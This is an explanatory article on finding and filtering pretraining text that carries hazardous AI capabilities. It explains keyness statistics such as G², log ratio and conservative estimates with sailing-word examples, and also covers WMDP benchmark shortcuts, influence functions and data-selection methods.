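# Finding the training text behind hazardous AI capabilities with word statistics

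## What is capability-bearing text, and how would one know it had been found?

Large language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the long first stage of training. A developer runs a huge collection of text through the model, which adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts each next piece of text well from the text before it. In the process, the model learns grammar, facts and skills, along with some knowledge that developers would rather leave out, such as specialist material that could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into a computer network. Researchers therefore try to find the text that teaches such knowledge and remove it before training begins. One method, from corpus linguistics (the study of language through large bodies of text), compares word counts in known hazardous documents and ordinary documents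 to find words that are unusually common in the hazardous ones. Other researchers train classifiers to recognise the text, or estimate how much each piece of text influenced a finished model.

A text collection of this kind is a corpus, made up of documents such as web pages or scientific papers. The model reads a document as a string of tokens, which are words or parts of words. A run of consecutive tokens inside a document is a span. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) pretrained models on about 500 billion tokens in 409,935,485 documents, an average of about 1,200 tokens each. Other recent corpora contain trillions of tokens. Nobody can read that much, so the search has to be automatic, and with an error rate of one per cent it would misclassify millions of documents.

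### Why search before training

Remedies applied after pretraining don't hold up well. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users get around the refusals with jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass them) or fine-tuning (a shorter round of further training on chosen examples). Unlearning tries to remove the knowledge from a finished model, but Glarou and Jaggi (2026) note in *DETER* that fine-tuning can rapidly undo it, while filtering the pretraining corpus withstands fine-tuning for longer. Their own method, which actively suppresses a subject during pretraining, does better than filtering alone, but it also uses a filtered corpus, so someone still has to find the text first.

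The problem is most serious for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, alter and pass on. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that no developer can recall such a model. Knowledge is also hard to remove once a model has learned it. Keeping it out of the training text is more robust, but O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered text could still use hazardous information when someone put it in the prompt.

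Developers filter their training data but mostly say little about how. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated filtering for personal data and sexual content, and leaves detection tailored to individual harms to future work. EleutherAI, the research group behind the *Deep Ignorance* biology experiments, complained in a blog post that no company reporting safety filtering had published its methods, how much text it removed or how the filtering affected the model.

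Filtering can also remove useful knowledge, since most hazardous subjects border on useful ones. The forget domain is the knowledge a developer wants the model to lack, and the retain domain is the knowledge it should keep. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as the forget domain and included neighbouring fields such as biology in the retain domain. Medicine was a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge, because the paper's models, with at most 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous capabilities.

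### Text about a subject, text that states knowledge, and text that matters to the model

Suppose a developer wanted a model that could not help people bake sourdough bread. A newspaper story about the queue outside a fashionable bakery is about the subject but does not explain how to bake. A recipe with the ratio of flour to water and the proving time does contain that knowledge, but the model may not depend on it. If ten thousand other pages give the same ratio, deleting this one changes nothing. A chapter on wild yeast in a brewing manual might help the model work out why a loaf failed to rise, even though the chapter never mentions bread.

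Capability-bearing text, in the strict sense, is text whose removal from the corpus would make the model less capable. Whether a text qualifies depends on the rest of the corpus and on the model trained on it. An expert can read a page and judge what it is about and what it states, but can't tell from reading alone whether removing it would make the model less capable.

Real models can also learn a capability from text that is not about it. Rathi and Radford give the example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model trained on English documents that occasionally quoted a little French. Users could get it to produce basic French. The documents were not about French, and a search for French documents would have missed them.

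In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compared text that states a fact with text that affects a model's prediction of it. For each of 5,415 factual prompts, they searched 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences for the ones behind the answer. They then gave an 8-billion-parameter model one extra training step on a single sentence and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer. Sentences known to state the fact raised that probability by 0.52% on average. Sentences picked by an influence method raised it by 0.90%, although fewer of them stated the fact. In a separate search of ordinary web text, one influential passage for a question about a man's native language stated only that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a reasonable guess.

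This is only indirect evidence about removing text, because an extra training step on a finished model tests the effect of adding it. Chang and colleagues also found that the two kinds of text overlapped more as models grew and trained longer. The gap may therefore be narrower in today's much larger models, but nobody has shown that it closes. Casper and colleagues still list it as an open problem whether unsafe capabilities can emerge from harmless text that a filter has approved.

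Most filters are built to detect stated knowledge, in the hope that it coincides with capability-bearing text. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier to detect whether a token is relevant to medical knowledge, but acknowledge that this objective is "really a proxy for what we actually want to remove". The classifier will flag some tokens that had no influence on medical capability and miss some influential tokens because they contain no medical knowledge. They argue that the proxy works well enough, since models trained on the filtered text scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. These scores are good evidence that the flagged text, taken together, included much of what the models needed, but they don't show how much of it made no difference.

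### Agreement with labelled documents

The easier of the two ways to test a search is to compare its results with documents that people have already labelled. Suppose 100 of the 10,000 web pages in a corpus explain how to bake sourdough. These pages are the targets, and their share of the corpus, 1%, is the base rate. If a filter flags 240 pages and 80 of them explain sourdough baking, the other 160 are false positives, or pages flagged by mistake.

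Precision is the share of flagged pages that are truly targets, 80 out of 240, or 33%. Recall is the share of targets that the filter flagged, 80 out of 100, or 80%. The F1 score combines them as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.33 × 0.80 / (0.33 + 0.80) ≈ 0.47

The harmonic mean stays low unless both numbers are high. Plain accuracy can't replace it, because a filter that flagged nothing would classify 99% of these pages correctly.

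Precision depends heavily on the base rate. The filter in the example wrongly flags only 160 of 9,900 harmless pages, or 1.6%. On a test set with 5,000 sourdough pages and 5,000 others, the same filter would catch 4,000 targets and flag about 80 harmless pages, for a precision of 98%. Researchers often build test sets with a large share of targets because they want to learn about targets, and the filter's precision on such a set can badly overstate its precision on the open web.

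The developer also has to decide whether it is worse to remove too much text or too little. Classifiers usually give a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which text is removed. For most of their experiments, Rathi and Radford chose the threshold with the highest F1, which weights precision and recall equally. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Their choice makes sense if a few overlooked documents are enough to teach a model. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering.

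At any threshold, a perfect F1 would show only that the filter agrees with the people who labeled the pages. If they marked pages that state knowledge, the filter finds pages of that kind.

### Retraining without the flagged text

To test whether the text mattered, researchers train two models with the same architecture and settings, one on the whole corpus and the other on what remains after filtering. O'Brien and colleagues also kept the number of training tokens equal by letting the filtered models go over their smaller corpus slightly more than once. If the filtered model does worse on the forget domain, the change to the data is the cause, which is EleutherAI's reason for saying that the design supports causal claims.

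The result applies to the flagged text as a whole. In the sourdough example, the filter removed the 160 harmless pages together with the 80 real ones, so a fall in baking ability would not show which of them had taught it. A filter that discarded half the corpus at random might also cause a fall, so researchers test the retain domain as well. If baking ability doesn't fall, the 20 missed pages may have been enough to teach it, or the model may have pieced the knowledge together from text that no labeller would have marked.

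Testing each document separately is infeasible because it would take one training run per document, and even a single run takes a lot of compute. O'Brien and colleagues report about 15,600 hours of GPU time for one of their 6.9-billion-parameter models, or five days on 128 chips. Few groups can train enough models to compare more than a handful of filters, so most choices in a filter's design are based on labelled documents alone.

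Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, use retraining to check a search method. They remove every sentence they can find with some property, such as a particular grammatical construction, and train a second, small model without them. When only the full model has learned the construction, they check whether the search method identifies the removed sentences. It often does, and it also finds related sentences, such as "the boy hurt his knee", which can support "the boy hurt himself". They trained each model from a single random start and acknowledge that influence estimates are sensitive to such randomness, so small differences in their results deserve little weight.

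### WMDP and its shortcuts

Testing a retrained model requires an exam on the forget domain, but an exam on weapons would itself be hazardous. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) uses proxy questions instead. Its Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one.

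WMDP distinguishes three levels of hazard: general science, which a model should keep; directly dangerous knowledge, which it should lack; and knowledge in between, which is a precursor to the dangerous kind, closely related to it or a component of it. The benchmark tests only the middle level. A model that scores low probably lacks knowledge it would need to help with an attack, but a high score is weaker evidence of capability, because a model may know the separate facts and be unable to combine them into a working sequence of steps. Because WMDP tests knowledge, even a retraining experiment that uses it measures capability only indirectly.

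The benchmark also supplies two labelled sets of biology papers. The forget set has 24,453 papers, including those used to write the questions, and the other set has 66,360 papers on general biology. Nearly all of this text is scientific prose. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a filter trained on it may do worse on lecture transcripts, news articles or exam papers, so they added rewritten versions of the papers to make the training text more varied.

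Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will score about 25%. On the biology part, WMDP-Bio, the unfiltered model of O'Brien and colleagues scored 52.79%, so filtering could lower the score by about 28 points before it reached chance. Part of that score did not come from knowledge of biology, since always choosing the longest answer gives 46%. When O'Brien and colleagues showed three other language models only the options, without the question, the models scored between 50% and 55%, and all three were right on the same 405 questions, 31.81% of the set. Three models guessing independently would all be right on about 20 questions. One of the three models had a reported knowledge cutoff before WMDP's release, so leaked answers are unlikely to explain its score.

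O'Brien and colleagues set these shortcut questions aside and kept the other 868. Their unfiltered model scored 43.20% on those. Some shortcuts probably remain, because they kept any question that at least one of the three models got wrong.

They also used a cloze form, which doesn't present the options together. The researchers give the model the question, calculate the probability it assigns to each of the four answers separately, and correct for length. The most probable answer counts as the model's choice. This works for 1,076 of the questions; the others make sense only with the options side by side. The unfiltered model scored 36.34% in this form. A filter's apparent success therefore depends a good deal on which version of the exam its makers report.

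### Three ways to search

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if a training example were given less weight or removed. It targets capability-bearing text directly, but it requires a trained model. Sindlinger and colleagues also found that the examples it ranks highest do not always have the property under study.

A classifier filter is a trained model that scores documents or tokens for unwanted content, so that a developer can remove those that score above a threshold. It looks for stated knowledge and can use context to distinguish, for example, the medical meaning of "virus" from the computer security one.

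Word statistics compare how often each word occurs in two sets of text: a study corpus, whose characteristic words a researcher wants to find, and a reference corpus of other text. The words that are distinctly more frequent in the study corpus can then serve as a blocklist, a list of terms whose presence flags a document. This method needs no trained model and very little computing, but it most directly detects a document's subject.

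## How do keyness statistics compare a corpus with a reference corpus?

Keyness is how much more typical a word is of the study corpus than of the reference corpus. To measure it, a program counts every word in both corpora, scores each word and lists the most characteristic words first. Rayson and Potts, in *Analysing keyword lists*, trace the method to a 1982 comparison of a million words of American English with a million words of British English, and to Mike Scott's program WordSmith Tools, which let researchers compare complete word lists. They treat a keyword list as a starting point for reading, and most published advice on keyness assumes that a person will then read the words in context.

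The counts depend on what the program treats as a word. Software that splits text at spaces will count "halyard", "halyards" and the variant spelling "halliard" as three different words, and software that ignores capitals will count "Polish" and "polish" as the same word. Rayson and Potts cite a study of Early Modern English in which standardising the spelling changed the keyword rankings. In the worst case, the correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.6 (identical rankings would give 1). They expect a similar effect in emails and social media posts.

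### From a table of counts to G²

Suppose the study corpus contains 1 million words about sailing and the reference corpus 10 million words of general English. "Halyard" occurs 120 times in the first and 30 times in the second. Linguists arrange these counts in a two-by-two contingency table:

| | Sailing corpus | Reference corpus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "halyard" | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| all other words | 999,880 | 9,999,970 | 10,999,850 |
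| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 11,000,000 |

The next step is to work out where the 150 occurrences would fall if the word were equally common in both corpora. The sailing corpus has one eleventh of all the words, so it should have one eleventh of the halyards. With O₁ and O₂ for the observed counts in the two corpora, and N₁ and N₂ for the corpus sizes, the expected counts are:

E₁ = N₁ × (O₁ + O₂) / (N₁ + N₂) = 1,000,000 × 150 / 11,000,000 ≈ 13.6

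E₂ = N₂ × (O₁ + O₂) / (N₁ + N₂) = 10,000,000 × 150 / 11,000,000 ≈ 136.4

*Assessing Keyness using Permutation Tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) explains what "expected" means here with a thought experiment. Each of the 11 million words has a slip of paper, and the 150 slips for "halyard" are marked with an X. If someone repeatedly shuffles all the slips and draws a million, the number of marked slips in each draw will vary around 13.6 and practically never reach 120. However, real corpora grow by whole documents rather than one word at a time, and a single article on rigging may use "halyard" twenty times, so luck can produce larger differences than the thought experiment suggests.

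Log-likelihood, or G², combines the observed and expected counts into one score:

G² = 2 × [O₁ × ln(O₁ / E₁) + O₂ × ln(O₂ / E₂)]

For "halyard" this gives:

G² = 2 × [120 × ln(120 / 13.64) + 30 × ln(30 / 136.36)] ≈ 2 × (260.97 − 45.42) ≈ 431

The first term is positive because "halyard" occurs more often than expected in the sailing corpus, and the second is negative because it occurs less often than expected in the reference corpus. If both counts matched their expected values, both logarithms would be zero, and so would G².

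G² compares two explanations of the counts, one in which "halyard" has the same rate in both kinds of text and one in which each kind has its own rate. It is twice the natural logarithm of how many times as probable the counts are under the second explanation as under the first. A score of 431 means that separate rates make the counts more than 10⁹³ times as probable as a shared rate does.

*Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* (Dunning, 1993) introduced this measure to text analysis. Dunning used it to find word pairs that belong together in about 30,000 words of financial text from a Swiss bank, and noted that comparing general and specialised text in the same way would pick out the specialised vocabulary. *Comparing Corpora using Frequency Profiling* (Rayson and Garside, 2000) applied it to the full word lists of two corpora, which is how most people now use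 it.

Some programs also include the second row of the table, the counts of all other words, in the calculation. *Common statistics used in corpus linguistics* (Anthony, 2023) gives both versions. The longer version leaves the score for "halyard" at 431. The common word "water" occurs 3,000 times in the sailing corpus and 15,000 times in the reference corpus, and its score changes from 1,026 to 1,029. Rayson and Potts consider the short version adequate because the extra terms don't affect the ranking.

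Before G², researchers usually used chi-squared, which sums (O − E)² / E over the four cells of the table. It gives "water" a score of 1,252, about a fifth higher than G² does, but it gives "halyard" 913, more than twice its G² score. Dunning objected that chi-squared greatly exaggerates the evidence for rare items, and most words in a vocabulary are rare. In the bank's text, the pairs that chi-squared ranked highest occurred only once.

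Neither score shows which corpus uses the word more. A word that sailors avoid could score as high as one they favour, so researchers have to check the direction separately. *Visual Input and Its Framing Affect Undermine the Stability of Attribute-based Descriptions* (2026), a study of AI models that describe pictures, assigns each word to the set of descriptions where its rate is higher, then ranks the words in each set by G².

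Statisticians also use G² as a test. If a word has the same rate in both kinds of text, and words occur independently of one another, its score will exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time and 6.63 only 1% of the time. But a keyword analysis tests every word, and in a vocabulary of 35,000, about 1,750 would pass the 5% threshold by chance even if both corpora were samples of the same kind of text. To correct for this, R Documentation's *keyness*, the manual for a statistical program by the linguist Stephanie Evert, divides the 5% by the number of words tested, which here would raise the threshold to about 23. Rayson and Garside use G² only to rank words.

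### Log ratio and percentage difference

G² measures how strong the evidence is that two rates differ. In 2014 Andrew Hardie of Lancaster University proposed log ratio, which measures how large the difference is:

Log ratio = log₂[(O₁ / N₁) / (O₂ / N₂)]

"Halyard" occurs 120 times per million words in the sailing corpus and 3 times per million in the reference corpus, so it is 40 times as common, and its log ratio is log₂(40) ≈ 5.32. On the *Log Ratio* page of Lancaster's Centre for Corpus Approaches to Social Science (CASS), Hardie explains that 0 means equal rates and each extra point doubles the ratio, so a word with a score of 5 is 32 times as common in the study corpus. If a word never occurs in the reference corpus, the formula would divide by zero, so Hardie recommends adding 0.5 to the empty count. *Svarna* (2026), a research tool for Modern Greek, uses log ratio to find words that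 distinguish one kind of writing from another, such as Wikipedia articles from poetry.

*Keyness* (Gabrielatos and Marchi, 2011) introduces a related measure, %DIFF, which expresses the same comparison as a percentage increase over the rate in the reference corpus. For "halyard", the increase is 3,900%. Both measures depend only on the ratio of the two rates, so they rank words in the same order.

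"Water" occurs 3,000 times per million words in the sailing corpus and 1,500 times per million in the reference corpus, so its rate merely doubles:

| Word | Per million, sailing | Per million, reference | G² | Log ratio | %DIFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "halyard" | 120 | 3 | 431 | 5.32 | 3,900% |
| "water" | 3,000 | 1,500 | 1,026 | 1.00 | 100% |

By G², "water" is the more characteristic sailing word, with more than twice the score of "halyard". By log ratio, "halyard" is far ahead.

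### Strong evidence of a small difference

The two rankings disagree because "water" is so common. Its 18,000 occurrences leave almost no doubt that sailing texts use it more, even though they use it only twice as often. The ratio between the two corpora's rates is much larger for "halyard", but only 150 occurrences support it. G², a measure of significance, rises with both the number of occurrences and the ratio, while log ratio, a measure of effect size, depends only on the ratio.

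Rayson and Potts use invented counts to show how G² and log ratio differ. A word that occurs 100 times in one corpus of 10,000 words and 50 times in another of the same size has a G² of 16.99 and a log ratio of 1. When they make the corpora and the counts ten times larger, G² rises tenfold to 169.90 and log ratio stays at 1. In the larger corpora, a second word with counts of 1,000 and 824 has a G² of 17.01, almost the same as the first word had in the smaller corpora, but a log ratio of only 0.28. The second word's rate is about a fifth higher in one corpus than in the other, while the first word's rate is twice as high.

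A G² score is therefore hard to interpret without the corpus sizes. If both corpora were ten times as large and the rates stayed the same, "halyard" would score about 4,310, several times the current score of "water". A threshold that worked on one pair of corpora could let through far too many words on a larger pair.

Gabrielatos and Marchi tested how much the choice of measure matters in real text. They compared 96 million words from three British newspapers in 1993 with 156 million words from the same papers in 2005, and found 4,356 words whose frequency differed significantly. They ranked these words by G² and by %DIFF, and the two top-100 lists shared 3 words. "The" came second by G², although it was only 9.7% more frequent in 1993. "Serb" and "British" had similar G² scores, but "Serb" was about 1,500% more frequent in 1993 and "British" only 47% more frequent.

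They also compared a million words from the media section of the *Guardian* with 6 million words of its hard news. Here the two top-100 lists shared 38 words. Only 317 words were significant, so some overlap was much more likely than in the newspaper comparison. There is also less text, so fewer small differences in the frequency of very common words can reach a high G² score.

Gabrielatos and Marchi concluded that G² is the wrong measure of keyness, because linguists define a keyword by its unusual frequency, which G² does not measure. They would still use it to discard differences that could be due to chance. Pojanapunya and Watson Todd (2021), in *The Influence of the Benchmark Corpus on Keyword Analysis*, argue instead that significance scores suit research on how a whole type of text is written, while effect sizes suit research that looks for unusual words. Most linguists were slow to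 adopt effect sizes. In a survey of 84 keyword studies that Pojanapunya and Watson Todd cite, 81% of those that named their statistic used a significance score, usually G².

The usual advice today is to combine a significance test with an effect size. *Keyword Analysis* (Cvrček, 2026), an encyclopedia entry, describes a standard procedure that tests each word for significance and then ranks those that pass by effect size. Mildenberger recommends the same order. WordSmith accepts only words that pass all three of its tests (G², log ratio and a score that adjusts G² for corpus size), though users can switch tests off. The significance test is used because log ratio gives some of its highest scores to very rare words, whose rates may differ only by chance.

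Effect size has another advantage for anyone using the words to find documents. Suppose that one word in every thousand of a large web corpus belongs to a sailing text, and that the rates in the table hold for the rest. Other texts would then contain about 25 instances of "halyard" for each one in a sailing text, because the word is 40 times as common in sailing texts but there is 999 times as much other text. For "water", the figure would be about 500. This calculation needs only the ratio of rates and the share of sailing text. A list sorted by G² would put "water" first, even though it is much less useful for finding sailing texts. But a list of only words like "halyard" would miss sailing pages that never mention the rigging.

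High keyness also doesn't mean that a word is important to what a text explains. *Thinking about keyness*, a page in the manual for the program WordSmith, gives the example of a text about a farmer who grows wheat, oats and chickpeas, all equally important to the story. Chickpeas will get the highest score because people write about them less often elsewhere. The manual warns against relying on the order of a keyword list for this reason.

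### What the reference corpus changes

All of these scores compare two corpora, so changing the reference corpus can change the list even when the study corpus stays the same. Compared with general English, the sailing corpus will produce a list of words from the whole field, including "boat", "wind" and "water". Suppose the reference corpus instead covered boats of every kind, with "water" at 3,000 occurrences per million words and "halyard" at 60. The log ratio of "water" would fall from 1 to 0, and that of "halyard" from 5.32 to 1. The list would lose words that sailors share with canoeists and ferry captains but keep words specific to sails. With a reference corpus of other sailing texts, even "halyard" might disappear, leaving the names of particular boats and races.

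Rayson and Garside distinguish between comparing a sample with a large general corpus and comparing two corpora as equals. The general corpus serves as a norm, so it has to represent the language broadly. Corpora compared as equals each need to be fairly uniform, because otherwise one odd section can produce many of the differences between them.

In their own example, Rayson and Garside compared 103 pages of field notes and interviews from an air traffic control centre with a norm, 2.3 million words of spoken British English, after software had sorted the words into categories of meaning. As expected, the categories with the highest G² scores included authority ("controller", "chief") and flying. A less obvious one was general objects, where the word "strip" led them to the small printed cards that controllers use to track each flight. Science and technology also scored highly, but only because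 the software had mistaken an interviewee's initials, PH, for the measure of acidity. The researchers caught the mistake by reading the passages, and they stress that they are not proposing a fully automated method, whereas a filter for training text has to be fully automated.

According to the WordSmith manual, the choice of reference corpus usually makes little difference if the significance threshold is strict. Some of the early tests support this. Pojanapunya and Watson Todd describe a 2005 study in which reference corpora of 100 million words and one million words gave very similar lists of the top ten keywords. In 2006 Scott compared two texts with 22 random selections of different sizes from the British National Corpus, a 100-million-word collection of general English, and found that size had very little effect. Scott also tried Shakespeare's works as a deliberately absurd reference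 corpus for a modern text and still got reasonable keywords.

The formula helps to explain why the size of the reference corpus matters so little. If the reference corpus in the sailing example grew without limit while its word rates stayed the same, the G² score of "halyard" would rise from 431 to only about 651, and that of "water" from 1,026 to about 1,159. Beyond a certain point, more reference text adds little evidence because the amount of text in the study corpus limits it.

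The kind of text in the reference corpus matters more. When Scott used nine genres from the British National Corpus as reference corpora, the agreement between keyword lists ranged from 20% to 70%. *The reference corpus matters* (Geluso and Hirch, 2019) compared research by the staff of two university departments of applied linguistics, the study of language learning and use, with three reference corpora: other research in applied linguistics, newspapers and magazines, and fiction. Some keywords appeared with all three. Otherwise, the comparison with other applied linguistics research brought out what was particular to each department, while the other two brought out words typical of academic writing in the field.

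In a larger test, Pojanapunya and Watson Todd compared 400 applied linguistics articles, totaling 2.8 million words, with five reference corpora: other articles in the same field, articles in related fields such as psychology and education, science and engineering articles, transcripts of university speech, and the British National Corpus. They kept only words that occurred at least 200 times and in at least 40 of the 400 articles, then took the 100 with the highest G² from each comparison. Two lists shared 38.4 words on average, with a range of 3 to 77. Only 3 words appeared on all five lists.

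The lists also contained different kinds of words. Comparison with related fields produced subject words such as "language", "learners" and "vocabulary". Comparison with science articles also produced subject words, but the most noticeable feature was the number of personal pronouns, since applied linguists write about people and engineers mostly don't. The list from the comparison with speech included "of", "the" and "by". Pojanapunya and Watson Todd had expected the science comparison to bring out the broad subject matter, so even experienced analysts can misjudge what a reference corpus will show. The two researchers tested only one study corpus and acknowledge that the results may not generalise.

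Words that reflect style rather than subject interfere with a search for text on a particular subject. The comparison with the British National Corpus brought up "et", "al", "table" and "data", which are common in academic papers on any subject. The same problem arises when the known examples of hazardous knowledge are mostly scientific papers, as they are in WMDP. If such papers are compared with ordinary web pages, some of the words found will be typical of scientific papers in general. A reference corpus more similar to the papers removes many of these words, but it also removes words that the hazardous subject shares with related harmless subjects. Whether that is a loss depends on where the developer has drawn the line between the forget and retain domains.

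Using a reference corpus similar to the target corpus also produces keywords that occur in fewer documents. In Pojanapunya and Watson Todd's study, only 24% of the keywords appeared in more than half of the articles when the reference corpus came from the same field, compared with 72% when it was the British National Corpus and 94% when it was speech. A list of such narrowly used words would have to be longer to cover the same number of documents.

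In the same-field comparison, 68 words had a G² above 38.4, even though the researchers had chosen both sets of articles in the same way. Under the shuffled-slips assumption, a word with equal rates in both sets would score that high less than once in a billion draws. One of the keywords was "anxiety", which a few articles on nervous language learners could easily have pushed up the list. A very high G² can therefore mean only that one sample happened to include several documents on the same topic.

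### The same contrast with language models

Word counts don't capture order or context. Engineers who select training text for language models have made the same kind of comparison using two models instead of two word lists. In *Intelligent Selection of Language Model Training Data*, Robert Moore and William Lewis (2010) looked for text in a large general collection that resembled a small sample from one domain, such as parliamentary debates. They trained one model on the sample and another on general text, then used both to predict each sentence in the collection.

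Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts a text. It is the average, over all the words, of −log₂ of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Moore and Lewis score a sentence s by the difference between the two models:

Score(s) = H_domain(s) − H_general(s)

A low score means that the domain model predicts the sentence better than the general model does, and the method keeps sentences that score below a chosen threshold. The domain model alone would also favor short sentences of everyday words, which any model can predict easily. The general model corrects for this, much as a reference corpus does in a keyword comparison. Moore and Lewis found that the selected text produced better models of the domain, from less data, than random selection or two earlier methods.

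If both models use only the frequency of each word, the score of a sentence is exactly the average log ratio of its words with the sign reversed. With the rates from the sailing example, a ten-word sentence that contains "halyard", "water" and eight words with a log ratio of 0 would score −(5.32 + 1.00) / 10, or about −0.63. Models that also use context can do better, since they can distinguish a sailor's "sheet", which is a rope, from a bed sheet.

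*Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling* (2023), by Sang Michael Xie, Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, introduces DSIR, a method that counts single words and pairs of adjacent words in the target sample and in the raw collection. To keep the counts manageable, it assigns each word or pair to one of 10,000 buckets by a fixed formula, so unrelated terms often share a bucket. A document's weight is the probability of its words and pairs under the target counts divided by their probability under the raw counts. The logarithm of this weight is the sum of a log ratio for every word and pair in the document.

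DSIR then draws documents at random, favoring those with higher weights, so that the selection resembles the target as a whole rather than only its most typical documents. It can select 100 million documents from the Pile, a large public training corpus, in 4.5 hours. Models trained on text it selected to resemble Wikipedia and books scored 2 to 2.5 percentage points higher on a standard set of language tasks than models trained on randomly selected text. The shared buckets are a drawback for finding a narrow subject, because a rare technical term may share a bucket with a common phrase that accounts for nearly all of the bucket's count.

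Holdout loss applies the idea during training. Loss measures prediction error, and for language models it is cross-entropy, usually with natural logarithms. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning, and Not Yet Learnt*, Sören Mindermann, Jan Brauner and colleagues (2022) first train a small model on a separate holdout set of examples. They then score each candidate example by subtracting this model's loss from the loss of the main model as it trains. The score is high when the main model still predicts an example badly and the holdout model predicts it well, which suggests that the main model could learn something from the example that is relevant to the holdout set. Noisy examples get low scores because neither model can predict them. On a large set of clothing photographs from the web, the main model needed 18 times fewer training steps when it learned from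 the highest-scoring examples.

Because the main model keeps changing, an example's score falls once the model has learned its content. The ten-thousandth page with the same bread recipe would score much lower than the first, so the measure tracks capability-bearing text slightly better than a fixed word list can. But all three methods select text worth training on, and missing a good document there matters much less than missing a hazardous one in a filter.

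## How do rare and unevenly spread words mislead these statistics, and do corrections help?

Suppose the word "baggywrinkle" (old rope wrapped around rigging to protect the sails from chafing) occurs twice in the sailing corpus and never in the reference corpus. Hardie's rule replaces the zero with 0.5, so the rates are 2 per million words in the sailing corpus and 0.05 in the reference corpus, which gives a ratio of 40 and a log ratio of 5.32. "Halyard" has the same score, but it occurs 150 times.

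Ties like this are common because most words in a vocabulary are rare. Suppose 20,000 words occur exactly twice in the two corpora combined and are no more typical of sailing than of anything else. Each occurrence has a one in eleven chance of falling in the sailing corpus, so about 165 of these words will have both occurrences there by chance and tie with "halyard". The usual significance tests don't remove them, because two occurrences against none give a G² of 9.6, which is above the 1% threshold of 6.63.

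Mildenberger suggests adding 1 to both counts instead of changing only the zero. That lowers "baggywrinkle" to 4.91 and leaves "halyard" at 5.29, so a word with almost no evidence still ranks near the top.

*Measuring Keyness* (Evert, 2022) describes G² as biased towards common words and log ratio as biased towards very rare ones. Evert mapped the scores for all combinations of counts and found that applying a significance test before ranking the words hardly reduces log ratio's bias.

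Evert's own measure is a conservative estimate of the log ratio, roughly the smallest difference that the counts can support. For "halyard", the calculation goes as follows:

1. The sailing corpus has 120 of the 150 occurrences, or 80%.
2. A standard formula gives a confidence interval for this share, which is the range of true values that fit the observed count. Evert divides the permitted error of 5% by the number of words tested. With 35,000 words, the interval runs from about 61% to 93%.
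3. Each end of the interval, p, becomes a log ratio: log₂[(N₂ × p) / (N₁ × (1 − p))]. Here the results are 4.0 and 7.0.
4. The score is the end nearer to zero, 4.0. If the interval includes zero, the score is 0.

Two occurrences of "baggywrinkle" fit almost any share, from less than 0.1% to 100%, so its score is 0. "Water" loses very little, because its 18,000 occurrences leave a narrow interval:

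| Word | Sailing corpus | Reference corpus | G² | Log ratio | Conservative estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "halyard" | 120 | 30 | 431 | 5.32 | 4.0 |
| "water" | 3,000 | 15,000 | 1,026 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
| "baggywrinkle" | 2 | 0 | 9.6 | 5.32 | 0 |

The division in the second step is the Bonferroni correction, the same correction for many tests as before. Without it, testing 300,000 words at a threshold of one in a thousand would produce about 300 false positives if no word really differed. In *A new approach to (key) keywords analysis*, Gries (2021) shows how much a correction can change a list. Speeches from the 2016 campaigns of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump contain 10,317 different words, of which 2,597 passed the ordinary 5% threshold for G². After Holm's correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni's, 567 remained. Gries adds that keyword studies hardly ever make such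 a correction.

The correction also removes real sailing words. With these corpora, a word that never occurs in the reference corpus must occur at least six times in the sailing corpus for its conservative estimate to exceed 0. "Baggywrinkle" is a distinctive sailing word, but it occurs only twice, which is too few times to distinguish it from the 165 words that stood out by chance.

### Words that cluster in a few texts

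The calculations so far treat each occurrence of a word as separate evidence, but writers repeat themselves. Suppose the sailing corpus consists of 500 texts, and one of them is a cookbook for yacht crews that uses "simmer" 120 times. No other sailing text uses the word, and the reference corpus has 30 occurrences. These are the same counts as for "halyard", so "simmer" gets the same G² of 431, log ratio and conservative estimate, even though it is on the list only because of one book.

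Lijffijt, Nevalainen and colleagues (2016), in *Significance Testing of Word Frequencies in Corpora*, found an example in 409 works of British fiction. Male authors used the name "Matilda" 57 times per million words and female authors 20 times. The counts, 408 and 169, give a G² of about 141, far above any usual threshold. But all 408 of the men's uses came from one text, and 155 of the women's came from another. They also tried the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the texts by their rate of the word and checks whether one group's texts tend to rank higher. By that test, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 19% of the time.

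To find out how often this happens, Lijffijt and colleagues took the first 2,000 words of each text, then randomly divided 400 of these extracts into two sets of 200. They did this 500 times and tested 3,302 words on each division. Because the divisions were random, a sound test should report a difference at the 5% level in about 5% of them, and likewise at other levels. G² departed from this pattern for 65% of the words, including some of the most common and most evenly spread. The rank-sum test departed from it for only 3.6%, all of them infrequent and poorly spread.

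Shuffling individual words instead of whole texts broke up the clusters. G² then gave too many low probabilities for only 3.9% of the words, so its errors had come mainly from clustering, not from a flaw in the formula.

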